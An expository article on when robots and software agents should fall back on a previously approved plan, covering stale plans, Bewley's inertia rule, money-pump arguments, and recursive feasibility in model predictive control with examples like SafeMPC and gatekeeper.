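# Falling back on the last approved plan, and how such plans go stale

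## What is the last approved plan, and when would an agent fall back on it?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that an agent works out before taking them. The agent may be a robot, a program that books travel or the controller of a chemical plant. Usually, the agent or a person checks the plan before the agent carries it out. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of software agents that explicitly separates planning from execution. In it, a plan becomes executable only when the required decisions about policy, authority, trust and confidence accompany it. An approved plan is a sequence of actions that passed the agent's test for acting, or a person's review, at a known time and on known assumptions. The definition includes the time and the assumptions because a plan that rightly passes a check at nine o'clock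 may fail the same check five minutes later.

Some agents keep several plausible models of the world, meaning models that they have not ruled out and that they consult before acting, and adopt a plan only if it is acceptable under every one. "Acceptable" needs a definite criterion, such as a chance of collision below one in ten thousand under that model. If one of the models is accurate, a plan that is acceptable under all of them is also acceptable in the real world. However, a plan that is acceptable under one model may be unacceptable under another, so the agent may find no plan that passes.

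Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard from a loading door to a side gate. At 9:00 it has three models of the yard: the yard is clear (90% probability), someone has left goods in it (7%), or someone has taken the cover off a drain (3%). A cut-off determines which models count as plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) take the models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a fixed share of the agent's belief. If that share is 95%, the robot keeps the clear-yard and goods models, which together cover 97%, and drops the drain model. It finds a route that is acceptable under both remaining models and sets off.

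By 9:05 the robot is halfway across, and its camera picks up a dark patch about a metre to the left of the route. The patch could be a shadow, a flattened box or a hole. The probabilities shift to 40%, 35% and 25%, so the robot now needs all three models to get past 95%. It tries replanning, which means computing and approving a new plan from its present situation. A detour to the left follows the line of the drain, so the drain model rejects it. A detour to the right crosses the forklift lane, where there is probably a forklift about if someone has just put goods down, so the goods model rejects it. No new route passes, and although the robot still has the 9:00 route in memory, nobody has checked that route against the drain model.

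### Carry on, stop or ask

When the robot can't approve a new plan, it can continue along the 9:00 route, stop, or ask a person. Whichever it does is its fallback. This discussion compares continuing with stopping. Asking may well be the best option, but it is a separate subject, covered by work such as *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting. Asking also rarely settles what the robot should do while it waits. If the person takes a minute to answer, the robot has to either keep moving or stand still for that minute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay is longer than its remaining safety margin.

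Most people would expect a robot to stop, and real delivery robots do. Fortune (2025) reported that one in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat. A photograph from NJDOT BPRC, a New Jersey centre for walking and cycling, shows another stopped at a kerb ramp blocked by an illegally parked vehicle, working out whether its route is still feasible. But stopping has consequences too. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, according to *Physical AI*. A wheeled robot won't fall, but it may block someone's way. In 2019, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh kept a woman in a wheelchair from reaching the pavement after she had crossed a busy junction, leaving her in the street.

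Designers also differ on whether a stop needs its own approval. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no admissible action first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range, so the stop is itself an approved plan. If braking fails, the robot backs up to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then searches again with more candidates, then calls for a human operator. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, also brakes when it has no admissible trajectory, but this braking does not have to pass the check that a verified trajectory passes.

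### Why not test the old route again?

If the yard robot can check the rest of the 9:00 route against all three models, it should, and the result often settles what to do. A route that passes is a freshly approved plan, so the robot needs no fallback. If the route fails, it is stale. A stale plan is an approved plan that would fail its own test for approval if the agent ran the test now. The robot would then be continuing despite knowing that the plan fails at least one model's check, and the only reason left to do so would be that stopping is worse.

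However, the robot may have no time for the test, or may have searched only a limited batch of candidates. An empty result from a limited search does not prove that no acceptable route exists, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* adds a second, larger search. In either case, the 9:00 route may be stale or still good, and the robot has not determined which. Engineers can design some controllers to avoid this situation by giving them a property called recursive feasibility, which guarantees that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

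The agent may instead check whether every model rates a new plan better than the status quo, rather than whether every model rates it safe enough. The status quo is the option that stays in force unless the agent prefers another. Economists know this kind of test from Truman Bewley's inertia rule. If the models disagree, the status quo stays in place, even if nobody has shown that it is any good. The robot's behavior then depends heavily on what the designer counts as the status quo. With the same models and evidence, the robot drives on if the status quo is the 9:00 route and stops if it is standing still.

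When the robot started looking for another route at 9:05, it was reconsidering its plan, which means it reopened the question that the plan had settled. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes this from revision, which means changing the plan once the agent has chosen something else. His example is a traveller who plans to see a musical in New York. When a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington, the traveller may think again and still go to New York. The yard robot has also reconsidered its plan without revising it.

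### Worse, unsafe or unauthorised

When people call a plan out of date, they may mean that it is no longer the best plan, that it is no longer safe, or that the agent no longer has authority to carry it out.

A plan that is merely no longer the best can be harmless. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, describe a food delivery robot that can take a ten-minute road or a twenty-minute one. A freight train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40, and the robot cannot leave until the chef has finished cooking. Suppose it plans to take the fast road, waiting for the train if necessary, and gets the food at 3:25. It will wait until 3:40 and arrive at 3:50, five minutes later than if it had taken the slow road, but the delay endangers nobody. An agent can even have good reason to keep such a plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan,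 or Abandon*, derives conditions under which an agent should keep following a plan it would never choose afresh, because changing plans has drawbacks, including for people and other agents who rely on the current one.

If the plan doesn't include waiting, the same delay makes it unsafe. A robot that has only a fixed list of movements, timed for a departure at 3:10, will drive into the train if it starts them at 3:25, even though the list hasn't changed. Tewari's kind of reasoning is of limited use here because it weighs a plan's value against the effort of repairing or replacing it, and an agent with a hard limit on collisions is not supposed to trade that limit for convenience.

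An agent can lose the authority to carry out a plan even when that plan is still the best and safest available. If the customer cancels the order at 9:03, the robot no longer has authority to deliver the parcel, even if the yard is empty and the route is ideal. Software agents face this problem constantly because their credentials can remain valid after the permission behind them has ended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways this can happen: another agent may already have spent the whole sum authorised for the task, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may already have gone through, or someone may have revoked the grant.

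Which of these makes a plan stale depends on what the approval tested for. The yard robot's test covers collisions, so the 9:00 route does not go stale when a shorter route appears. Awkwardly, it does not go stale when the order is cancelled either, unless the test also covers permission.

### Five ways in which a plan ages

A plan can lose its approval's support in at least five ways:

- The world moves: at 9:04 a driver parks a van across the route.
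- The agent drifts from the predicted state: a wheel slips on wet ground, and the robot is half a metre from where the plan has it.
- The set of plausible models changes: the drain cover has been off since yesterday, and the robot has only now seen evidence of it.
- The permission or purpose lapses: the customer cancels, or the yard closes to robots at 9:05.
- The plan runs out of steps: the route ends at the gate, and the gate is locked.

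The change in the models is the easiest to overlook, because it can happen while the yard stays the same. Cohen and Hutter note that the set of top models changes with each observation, so an agent of this type may lose an approval just by observing more.

Drift is easier to catch, since the plan specifies where the agent should be. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a robot arm executes only verified routes. It halts if it gets stuck or comes closer to an obstacle than the plan predicted, then replans from the pose in which it stopped. A camera or wheel sensor can't detect that permission has lapsed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore argue for deciding a software agent's authority each time it calls an outside tool, instead of granting broad trust at the start.

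When the world changes gradually, an agent can try to estimate how long an approval will last. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) study approvals that are correct when a language model checks an action but stale by the time the action takes effect, with no attacker involved. They call the estimated time an approval stays correct its validity horizon, measured from when the facts behind it were observed. If the yard robot's camera took its picture at 8:59:40 and the approval came through at 9:00, the approval is five minutes and twenty seconds old at 9:05. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can make an approval stale sooner than estimated.

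Part of a plan can go stale while the rest remains valid. Tewari counts how many actions an agent must recheck when one of them, picked at random, turns out to be impossible. With ten independent errands, the agent rechecks only one. With a route of ten legs, each starting where the last one ended, it rechecks five and a half on average, because every leg after the impossible one depends on it.

A plan can still go stale while the robot is stopped. A parked robot no longer uses up the steps of its plan and should not drift, but vans still arrive, orders still expire and new evidence still comes in. The robot therefore needs fresh observations of itself and its surroundings before resuming its old plan, as *Physical AI* advises.

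### What published cautious agents fall back on

Researchers have proposed several agents that act cautiously over a set of models, but those described here don't fall back on an old plan. The yard robot's cut-off comes from Cohen and Hutter's agent, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across its plausible models. It defers to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, when the mentor looks likely to do sufficiently better or when the worst-case value is zero. Some policy always has the best worst case, so disagreement among the models alone never leaves the agent without a plan, as it could under a rule of unanimity.

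*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closer. Its agent imitates a demonstrator, giving each action the lowest probability assigned by any model it considers plausible. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.1 to turning right, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The agent turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks the demonstrator to choose.

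*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the veto to harm. One version of its guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit under any sufficiently credible theory. In the paper's simulation, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action. A robot in a yard can't exit this way, and the closest it can come is to stop.

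More recent designs divide in the same way. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent learns to expect high rewards and to treat novel situations as if they might bring an enormous loss. It yields to a mentor whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold, until its confidence returns. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) does without a mentor, since one may not be available. Its agent chooses each round between following an existing policy and abstaining, which always brings a reward of exactly zero. This design assumes that stopping is safe, which suits some tasks but not a legged robot in mid-stride or a delivery robot at the top of a kerb ramp.

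## Does a rule of unanimous agreement favour the old plan?

A rule of unanimous agreement favours the old plan only if the designer has named that plan the status quo. This follows from the theory behind Bewley's inertia rule, which he developed in the 1980s for agents who can't settle on a single set of probabilities.

The standard theory tells an agent to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and take the option with the highest total, its expected utility. That requires one probability for each outcome. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. His agent has a whole set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Echenique, Miyashita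 and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, write the rule like this:

$$f \succ g \iff \int u(f)\,d\mu > \int u(g)\,d\mu \quad \text{for all } \mu \in C$$

Here f and g are options, u measures how good an outcome is, and C is the set of distributions μ. For the yard robot, each plausible model gives one μ. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) compare the distributions to a board of experts, any of whom can veto f by ranking g above it.

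With so many vetoes, the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, which is different from a tie. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can't choose between bowling and a picnic. If this person valued the two equally, a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic would make them choose bowling, but many people would still be unable to choose.

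An agent whose preferences don't rank the available options still has to act, so Bewley adds inertia, which means that the agent keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. According to *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, the purpose is to prevent a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. Inertia does not follow from unanimity. In *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the journal version of his own paper, Bewley offers three ways to make inertia precise, and defending its rationality is part of the paper's central problem.

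### Two models and three options

Suppose the robot has two models of the yard and three options, with these expected utilities:

| | Old plan | New plan | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Model 2 | −5 | 4 | 0 |

If the old plan is the status quo, the robot keeps it, because the new plan and stopping are both better under model 2 but worse under model 1. If stopping is the status quo, the robot accepts the new plan, which is better than stopping under both models. It would refuse the old plan, which is worse than stopping under model 2.

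Only the alternative has to pass the rule's test. The old plan stays in force if, for each rival, there is at least one model under which it does at least as well as that rival. Here it does at least as well as both rivals under model 1, so it would stay even if the −5 were −5,000. The robot's 9:00 approval test would rule out a plan with a result like that, but Bewley's rule only compares options. A designer who adopts it for a robot therefore still needs a separate check that the status quo is safe.

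Economists call the easier standard that the status quo has to meet "justifiable preferences". *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes these preferences, due to Lehrer and Teper, in which one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well under at least one distribution. This relation ranks every pair, but it isn't transitive, as the table shows. Stopping is justifiable against the old plan because of model 2, and the old plan against the new plan because of model 1, but neither model justifies stopping against the new plan.

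An agent that commits to a single probability would often abandon the old plan. If model 1 has probability p, the old plan is worth 15p − 5 and the new plan 4 + 4p, so the old plan is worth more only when p is above 9/11, or about 82%. At even odds the new plan is worth 6 and the old plan 2.5. Bewley's agent still keeps the old plan if its set contains any distribution that gives model 1 more than 82%. If evidence narrows the set to probabilities between 50% and 80%, the new plan is worth more at every probability in the set, and the agent switches. As *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* points out, an agent is more likely to give up the status quo when it is less uncertain. This is awkward for an agent relying on an old approval, because it is most reluctant to switch when the models disagree most, and that disagreement is what put the approval in doubt.

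Echenique and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Their agent switches only if the alternative's worst case is better than the status quo's best case. Suppose the new plan, with its values of 8 and 4 under the two models, is now the status quo, and the robot finds a plan worth 9 and 5. Bewley's agent switches, because the latest plan is better under both models. Theirs doesn't, because 5 is less than 8. Stopping is easy to displace under either rule, since it is worth 0 whichever model is right. Under the stricter rule, a plan whose value is very uncertain can be much harder to displace, because the alternative's worst case has to beat that plan's best case.

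### Who chooses the status quo?

Bewley's theory takes the status quo as given. For an investor, it is naturally the portfolio they already hold, but for a robot halfway across a yard, it could be the route, the current speed or a standstill.

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* notes that inertia also doesn't help in choosing among several alternatives that all beat the status quo. Suppose the robot is stopped and finds a second new plan, worth 5 under model 1 and 6 under model 2. Both new plans beat stopping, but neither beats the other. The robot has to pick one some other way, perhaps at random. Michael Bratman's philosophy of intention addresses this kind of choice. If the plan the robot picks then becomes the status quo, inertia keeps the robot from switching to the other.

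The same discussion paper shows that a mixture of two options can beat the status quo even when neither option does alone. Say a left detour is worth 6 under model 1 and −4 under model 2, and a right detour is worth −4 and 6. Neither detour beats stopping under both models, but a coin toss between them is worth 1 under both, so the robot should accept the toss. Once the coin has landed, however, the chosen detour is worse than stopping under one model, so the robot refuses to take it if stopping is still the status quo.

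A designer could rank the options by their worst cases instead of using a status quo, which here selects the new plan. But Bastianello and colleagues show that an agent that uses worst cases to decide when there is no unanimous agreement may regret its decision when it learns more. Their remedy is to add distributions to the set, which makes unanimous agreement rarer.

### Can a series of reasonable swaps leave the agent worse off?

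The main argument for inertia is that an agent without it can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that when people lack a preference between their options, choosing arbitrarily endangers goals they do have, and that keeping the status quo is the most obvious way to remove the danger.

Suppose the robot has adopted the new plan in the table and may swap freely between unranked options. It can swap the new plan for the old one, which is better under model 1, and then swap the old plan for stopping, which is better under model 2. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they replace a plan worth 8 or 4, depending on the model, with an option worth 0.

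Bales and colleagues describe a version that can repeat forever. An agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better B+. It trades A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade to B+, trades that for A, and starts again. They leave the problem open but mention that committing to plans or taking account of past choices might solve it.

Inertia prevents these losses by forbidding the first swap. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on AI safety, proposes a looser policy, under which an agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it turned down earlier. The robot may then swap the new plan for the old one, but it may not go on to stop, because it has already turned down something better than stopping. The essay argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which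 choices are coming and it can predict what it will do when they come. Such an agent moves on to a second choice only if at least one result available there is no worse than anything it is giving up, and it can then pick that result.

A formal version applies the policy to whole plans. At each choice, the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan. Among those left, it rules out any that it earlier ranked below another. If the agent knows the choices ahead, a plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable at every later step, and the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

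One objection is that an agent that picks a plan and holds to it behaves from then on as if it had preferred that plan all along. One reply is that the initial choice was open, and that the agent might choose differently if it faced that choice again. Both points are correct, but someone standing in the robot's way at 9:06 cares about how the robot behaves after it has chosen.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) objects to letting past options count at all. In his example, an agent gives up A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. By the second swap, A is no longer available, so having once had it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide the choice. He places the mistake at the first swap, when the agent gave up A knowing what might follow.

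Suppose the robot has passed up the new plan and can no longer reach it. The policy in *There are no coherence theorems* still forbids it to stop, because stopping is worse than the plan it passed up. The robot must therefore continue on a route worth −5 under model 2. Gustafsson's view allows it to stop, which makes his view the better one for a robot that may be heading towards an open drain.

Inertia can also cause a loss. Suppose the robot is stopped, and the new route branches off the old one a few metres ahead. If the robot judges one swap at a time, it refuses to set off along the old route because of model 2, so it never reaches the branch. It stays at 0 when it could have had 8 or 4. *Why Not Subagents?* argues more generally that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, even by those preferences, if it commits in advance to more complete ones. A robot that compares whole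 sequences can avoid this loss without changing its preferences, since driving to the branch and turning off amounts to taking the new plan. However, it has to know that the branch will be open, because if a parked van blocks the turn, the robot will be on the old route and unable to switch to the new one there.

The argument about swaps doesn't favour the old plan if the only options are the three in the table. Neither the new plan nor stopping is worse than the old plan under both models, so no series of swaps that starts with the old plan can end in a clear loss. The argument becomes relevant if pausing makes the old plan worse. Suppose that after a pause the old plan is worth only 9 under model 1 and −6 under model 2. A robot that stops and then resumes is worse off under both models than if it had kept going, and it loses more each time it repeats the cycle. But a robot that stops and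 stays stopped also avoids that loss. The argument is therefore a reason not to keep switching between stopping and driving, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should drive or stand still.

It also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same between swaps. The drain model joined the robot's set at 9:05, which may give the robot good reason to rank its options differently. Changing course because of new evidence is not the inconsistency that inertia is meant to prevent.

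### When is sticking a sign of good judgement?

Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, consider people who stick with something without thinking about it. For example, Mary goes to work each morning without ever considering resigning. If she did the calculation, she would probably find that staying was best, because little has changed since she last thought about it. Gilboa and Wang ask which patterns of sticking and changing could come from someone who did weigh the evidence.

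They also suggest that a default can carry information. An employee who accepts the standard pension contribution may reasonably assume that it suits most people like them, but that inference fails if whoever set the default gave it little thought. An approved plan also carries information, because it passed a check, but the yard robot's check at 9:00 didn't include the drain model.

In their model, the agent counts how often it has seen each type of case, meaning any relevant piece of evidence. One theory, t₀, holds that the status quo is best, while rival theories favour something else. Each theory gives a probability to every type of case. The agent keeps the status quo if, for every rival theory t,

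$$\prod_c t_0(c)^{I(c)} \ \ge\ d_t \prod_c t(c)^{I(c)}$$

where I(c) is the number of cases of type c. Each product is the probability of the evidence under that theory. The number d_t is above 0 and at most 1, and the smaller it is, the bigger the head start for the status quo.

Suppose each picture from the robot's camera shows either clear ground or a dark patch. A patch appears in 10% of pictures if the old route is still best, and in 50% if another course is better. After two clear pictures and one patch, the evidence has probability 0.081 under t₀ and 0.125 under the rival theory. With d_t at 0.5, the rival's figure is halved to 0.0625, which is below 0.081, so the robot keeps the old route. After four clear pictures and two patches, the probabilities are about 0.0066 and 0.0156. Half of 0.0156 is 0.0078, which is above 0.0066, so the robot changes course, even though the proportion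 of patches is the same. Gilboa and Wang's own example is someone who dismisses one hate crime as an aberration but emigrates after ten.

This account is testable because it predicts that if new evidence makes an agent leave the status quo, more evidence of exactly the same kind can't bring it back. A robot that stops at the second patch and drives on at the third would contradict that prediction. The robot could still be rational, because Gilboa and Wang allow for agents that are also learning how far to trust their sources. For example, people may follow a pop star's endorsement until the advertisements become so frequent that they look suspicious. Likewise, a third patch in the same corner of the picture might mean there is dirt on the lens.

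Gilboa and Wang's agent gives the old plan less protection than Bewley's does. It abandons the plan once a rival theory explains the evidence sufficiently better, whereas Bewley's agent can keep a plan for as long as one model in its set still favours it. But the inequality contains only probabilities, not the stakes. The agent acts on one theory as if it were true. Gilboa and Wang show that this can agree with maximising expected utility in a case where the theories start out equally probable, every correct guess is worth 1 and every wrong guess is worth 0. In the yard, some wrong guesses do much more harm than others. A needless stop delays a parcel by a few minutes, while driving on when the cover is off could put the robot in the drain. If the theory that the old route is best has a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, this rule keeps the robot on the route, however bad the fall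 would be.

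## Why can a controller safely follow the plan it made a moment ago?

Bewley's rule needs a separate check that the old plan is safe, and control engineers can provide one. They build every plan so that its unused part is still acceptable if the controller finds nothing better a moment later.

The technique belongs to model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The controller of a chemical plant might plan the next hour in one-minute steps, set the valves for the first minute, measure the temperatures and then plan the next hour again. It will never carry out most of the other 59 minutes as planned, but it works them out because a valve setting that looks good for one minute may leave no acceptable setting for the next.

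### A car that coasts before it brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from a stationary obstruction. The controller has several models of the road and the brakes, with different maximum braking rates, all at least 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a braking rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, so at 6 m/s² the car needs 400/12, or 33.3 m. The controller approves a plan to coast for 0.5 s, which covers 10 m, and then brake to a standstill. In the worst case, the car stops after 43.3 m, 1.7 m short of the obstruction.

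After 0.25 s the car has 40 m left. The controller tries to approve another plan of the same form, with 0.5 s of coasting, but that would again need 43.3 m. The old plan has only 0.25 s of coasting left, so the rest of it needs 5 m plus 33.3 m, or 38.3 m. The margin is still 1.7 m, because the car has used exactly the distance that the plan allowed for the first 0.25 s.

The old plan is safe only if the car follows it to the end, including the braking. At 0.5 s the car has 35 m left and has to brake. If it coasts for another quarter-second because the controller is still computing a new plan, it will have 30 m left and need 33.3 m to stop. Following the approved plan therefore differs from continuing the current action, although the two look the same for the first half-second.

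A controller that leaves braking out of its plans can hit an obstruction even though none of its plans contains a collision. Suppose it plans one second ahead and accepts any plan that ends short of the obstruction. Coasting for one second covers 20 m, so it accepts coasting with 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25 m left. With 20 m left, it rejects coasting and brakes. At 6 m/s², the car is still moving at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h, when it hits the obstruction.

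### The proof, one line at a time

The car has an acceptable plan left at every step, so it has recursive feasibility. To prove this property in general, write x for the state of the system (for the car, its speed and the distance left), u for an action, and f(x, u) for the state that the model predicts next. A plan of N steps is acceptable if

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U \quad (i = 0,\dots,N-1), \qquad x_N \in X_f$$

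X is the set of states the system is allowed to be in, and U is the set of actions it can perform. X_f, the terminal safe set, is a part of X in which a known simple controller, κ, can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, X_f contains every state where it is stopped short of the obstruction, and κ keeps the brake on. If each step lasts a quarter of a second, 16 steps are enough for the half-second of coasting and the 3.3 s of braking.

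The controller now carries out u₀. To show that an acceptable plan still exists, drop u₀ from the old plan and append one action of the terminal controller:

$$(u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1},\ \kappa(x_N))$$

This shifted plan meets every requirement, for the following reasons:

1. It starts from the system's actual state. The old plan predicted that u₀ would lead to x₁, and the system is in x₁ if the model is accurate.
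2. Its states up to x_N and its actions up to u_{N−1} are within the limits. They passed when the controller approved the old plan, and they still pass if the limits have not changed since.
3. The system can perform the appended action, assuming that κ asks only for actions in U whenever the state is in X_f.
4. The plan still ends in X_f, assuming that X_f is invariant under κ, which means that κ never takes the system out of it.

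The same argument applies at every later step, as long as the controller starts with an acceptable plan. For the car, the shift drops a quarter-second of coasting and adds a quarter-second of standing still with the brake on.

An agent with several plausible models can run the argument separately for each one. The guarantee then holds in the real world if one of the models is accurate and no models are added later. The car doesn't need a fully accurate model, since brakes stronger than the plan assumed only make it stop sooner.

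Most systems never end up exactly where a model predicts. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, deal with this by assuming that disturbances have a known limit. Their controller plans for an imaginary undisturbed copy of the system, with states z and actions v, and applies

$$u = v + K(x - z)$$

to the real one. The term K(x − z) steers the real system back towards the plan. It is strong enough to keep the error x − z inside a fixed set Ω, and the controller leaves room for Ω around the whole planned path. If steering corrections keep a car within 20 cm of its planned line in any crosswind, for example, the controller plans as if the lane were 20 cm narrower on each side.

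After one step, the real state is within Ω of the predicted state z₁. A new plan may start from any imaginary state that close to the real one, including z₁, so the shifted plan still works. This argument assumes a limit on the size of the disturbances instead of an accurate model.

### Why an acceptable plan can be enough for stability

Engineers usually want a system to be stable as well as safe, which means that it settles at a target and stays near it. The shifted plan helps to prove this too. Suppose each step has a cost ℓ that grows with the distance from the target and is zero only there, and a final charge V_f depends on where the plan ends. The plan's total cost is

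$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N)$$

Shifting the plan removes the cost of the first step, adds the cost of the appended step and changes the final charge. Engineers choose V_f so that each step of the terminal controller reduces it by at least the cost of that step:

$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big) + \ell(x,\kappa(x)) \le V_f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X_f$$

The appended step then adds nothing overall, and the shifted plan costs at most J − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

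If the old plan cost 100 and its first step cost 8, the shifted plan costs 92 or less. The controller can use any acceptable plan that costs no more than the shifted one, even if it isn't the best, and the shifted plan itself always qualifies. The total cost therefore falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since it can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, which brings the system to the target.

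Control theorists summarise this as "feasibility implies stability", but this omits some conditions. An acceptable plan with a higher objective value (lower is better) than the shifted plan could take the system away from the target again. Plans that start near the target must also have low objective values. If disturbances never stop, the system settles only in a region around the target.

### When the controller never needs the old plan

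In most MPC, the shifted plan appears only in the proof. It guarantees that the solver, the program that searches for plans, has at least one plan to find, and the solver usually finds a better one. For example, the car's solver might choose a plan that starts braking gently at 0.25 s.

Wabersich and Zeilinger describe two filters for a learned controller, which may propose an unsafe action. Only the second filter ever needs its old plan. The first applies the proposed action if it can find a path from the resulting state to the terminal set, and otherwise applies the closest action that allows such a path. If the terminal set is invariant, the proof holds and this filter always has a solution.

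They also allow a weaker terminal set. Once the system enters this set, it never breaks its safety limits, though it may leave the set. Adding one of the terminal controller's actions to the old plan may then produce a plan that ends outside the set, so the filter may find no acceptable plan at the next step. It therefore stores the last plan it found and follows that until it finds another. As it does so, it keeps correcting the difference between the real state and the planned one rather than just replaying the recorded commands. If it reaches the end of the stored plan, the system is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. The weaker condition helps because engineers can use any region they already know to be safe as the terminal set.

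Without a terminal set, an MPC controller can be left without a plan to follow. In *SCET-CBF*, Han and Han (2026) simulated a car-like vehicle crossing a field of moving discs. A controller that planned half a second ahead with no terminal constraint ended 1,374 of 2,500 runs without a command to execute. A version that planned one second ahead, and retried from other starting points when its solver failed, reduced the number to 754. In 694 of those runs the solver reported that no plan existed, and in the other 60 it stopped for other reasons. Han and Han point out that the solver searches only locally, so it may have missed a plan even when it reported that none existed.

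Even with a terminal set, the solver might fail to find an acceptable plan in time, because recursive feasibility guarantees only that one exists. A controller therefore has good reason to keep the shifted plan in memory.

### SafeMPC keeps a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes SafeMPC, a controller for systems whose behaviour it is still learning. Its statistical model predicts where the system will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The controller uses these predictions to compute a series of ellipsoids that contain the future states with high probability. A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies inside a known safe region.

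When SafeMPC can't find a new plan, it drops the first action of the old one, adds the safe region's controller to the end and follows the result. At the start, when there is no old plan, it fills the plan with copies of that controller. Koller and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a risk the designer chooses. This is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability at each step. A controller with a 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 independent steps has only a 37% chance of completing them all safely.

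Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the condition on the safe region as Wabersich and Zeilinger had, and tested what the return path contributes. In their simulation, a cart has to balance a pole while moving along a rail to a goal only 40 cm from the rail's end. The controller planned 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead for performance, with or without a separate two-step path back to safety. The costs below reflect the cart's distance from its goal during the last episode and exclude failed runs.

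| Steps planned for performance | Failures without a return path | Failures with one | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Each setting was run 48 times, with eight episodes repeated six times each. Without a return path, the controller failed in 42 runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, 5 runs when it planned 10, and 9 runs when it planned 15. At 5 steps, it seemed not to look far enough ahead to see the danger. At 15, the solver seemed to have trouble finding an acceptable plan, and the controller had nothing to fall back on without a return path. Adding the return path had a large downside at 5 and 10 steps and a small one at 15.

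The test was easier for SafeMPC than controlling a real machine would be. Koller and colleagues designed the safe controller from the cart's true equations, which an agent that is still learning wouldn't have. They also set the width of the ellipsoids by hand instead of using the value from the theory. The zero failures are good evidence that a return path prevents crashes in this task, but they don't test the probability in the theorem.

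A longer return path isn't always better. When Koller and colleagues had SafeMPC explore the behaviour of a simulated pendulum, it learned most with a return path of four steps. With one step it could barely leave the safe region, and with five the uncertainty at the end of the path grew so much that the controller rejected many useful experiments.

### Gatekeeper keeps the last committed trajectory

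Devansh Agrawal, Ruichang Chen and Dimitra Panagou published the gatekeeper method in 2024. It starts with a nominal trajectory, which pursues the robot's task but may be unsafe. For each of a range of switching times, gatekeeper builds a candidate trajectory that follows the nominal one until the switch, then follows a backup trajectory to a set of states where a controller can keep the robot safe. It simulates each candidate and commits the robot to the valid one with the latest switch. If none is valid, the robot keeps following the trajectory it last committed to.

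The proof is shorter than the one for MPC because the committed trajectory needs no extension. Its last part follows the controller that keeps the robot in the safe set, so it already continues indefinitely. At each step, the robot either has a new valid trajectory or is still following an old one that was valid throughout.

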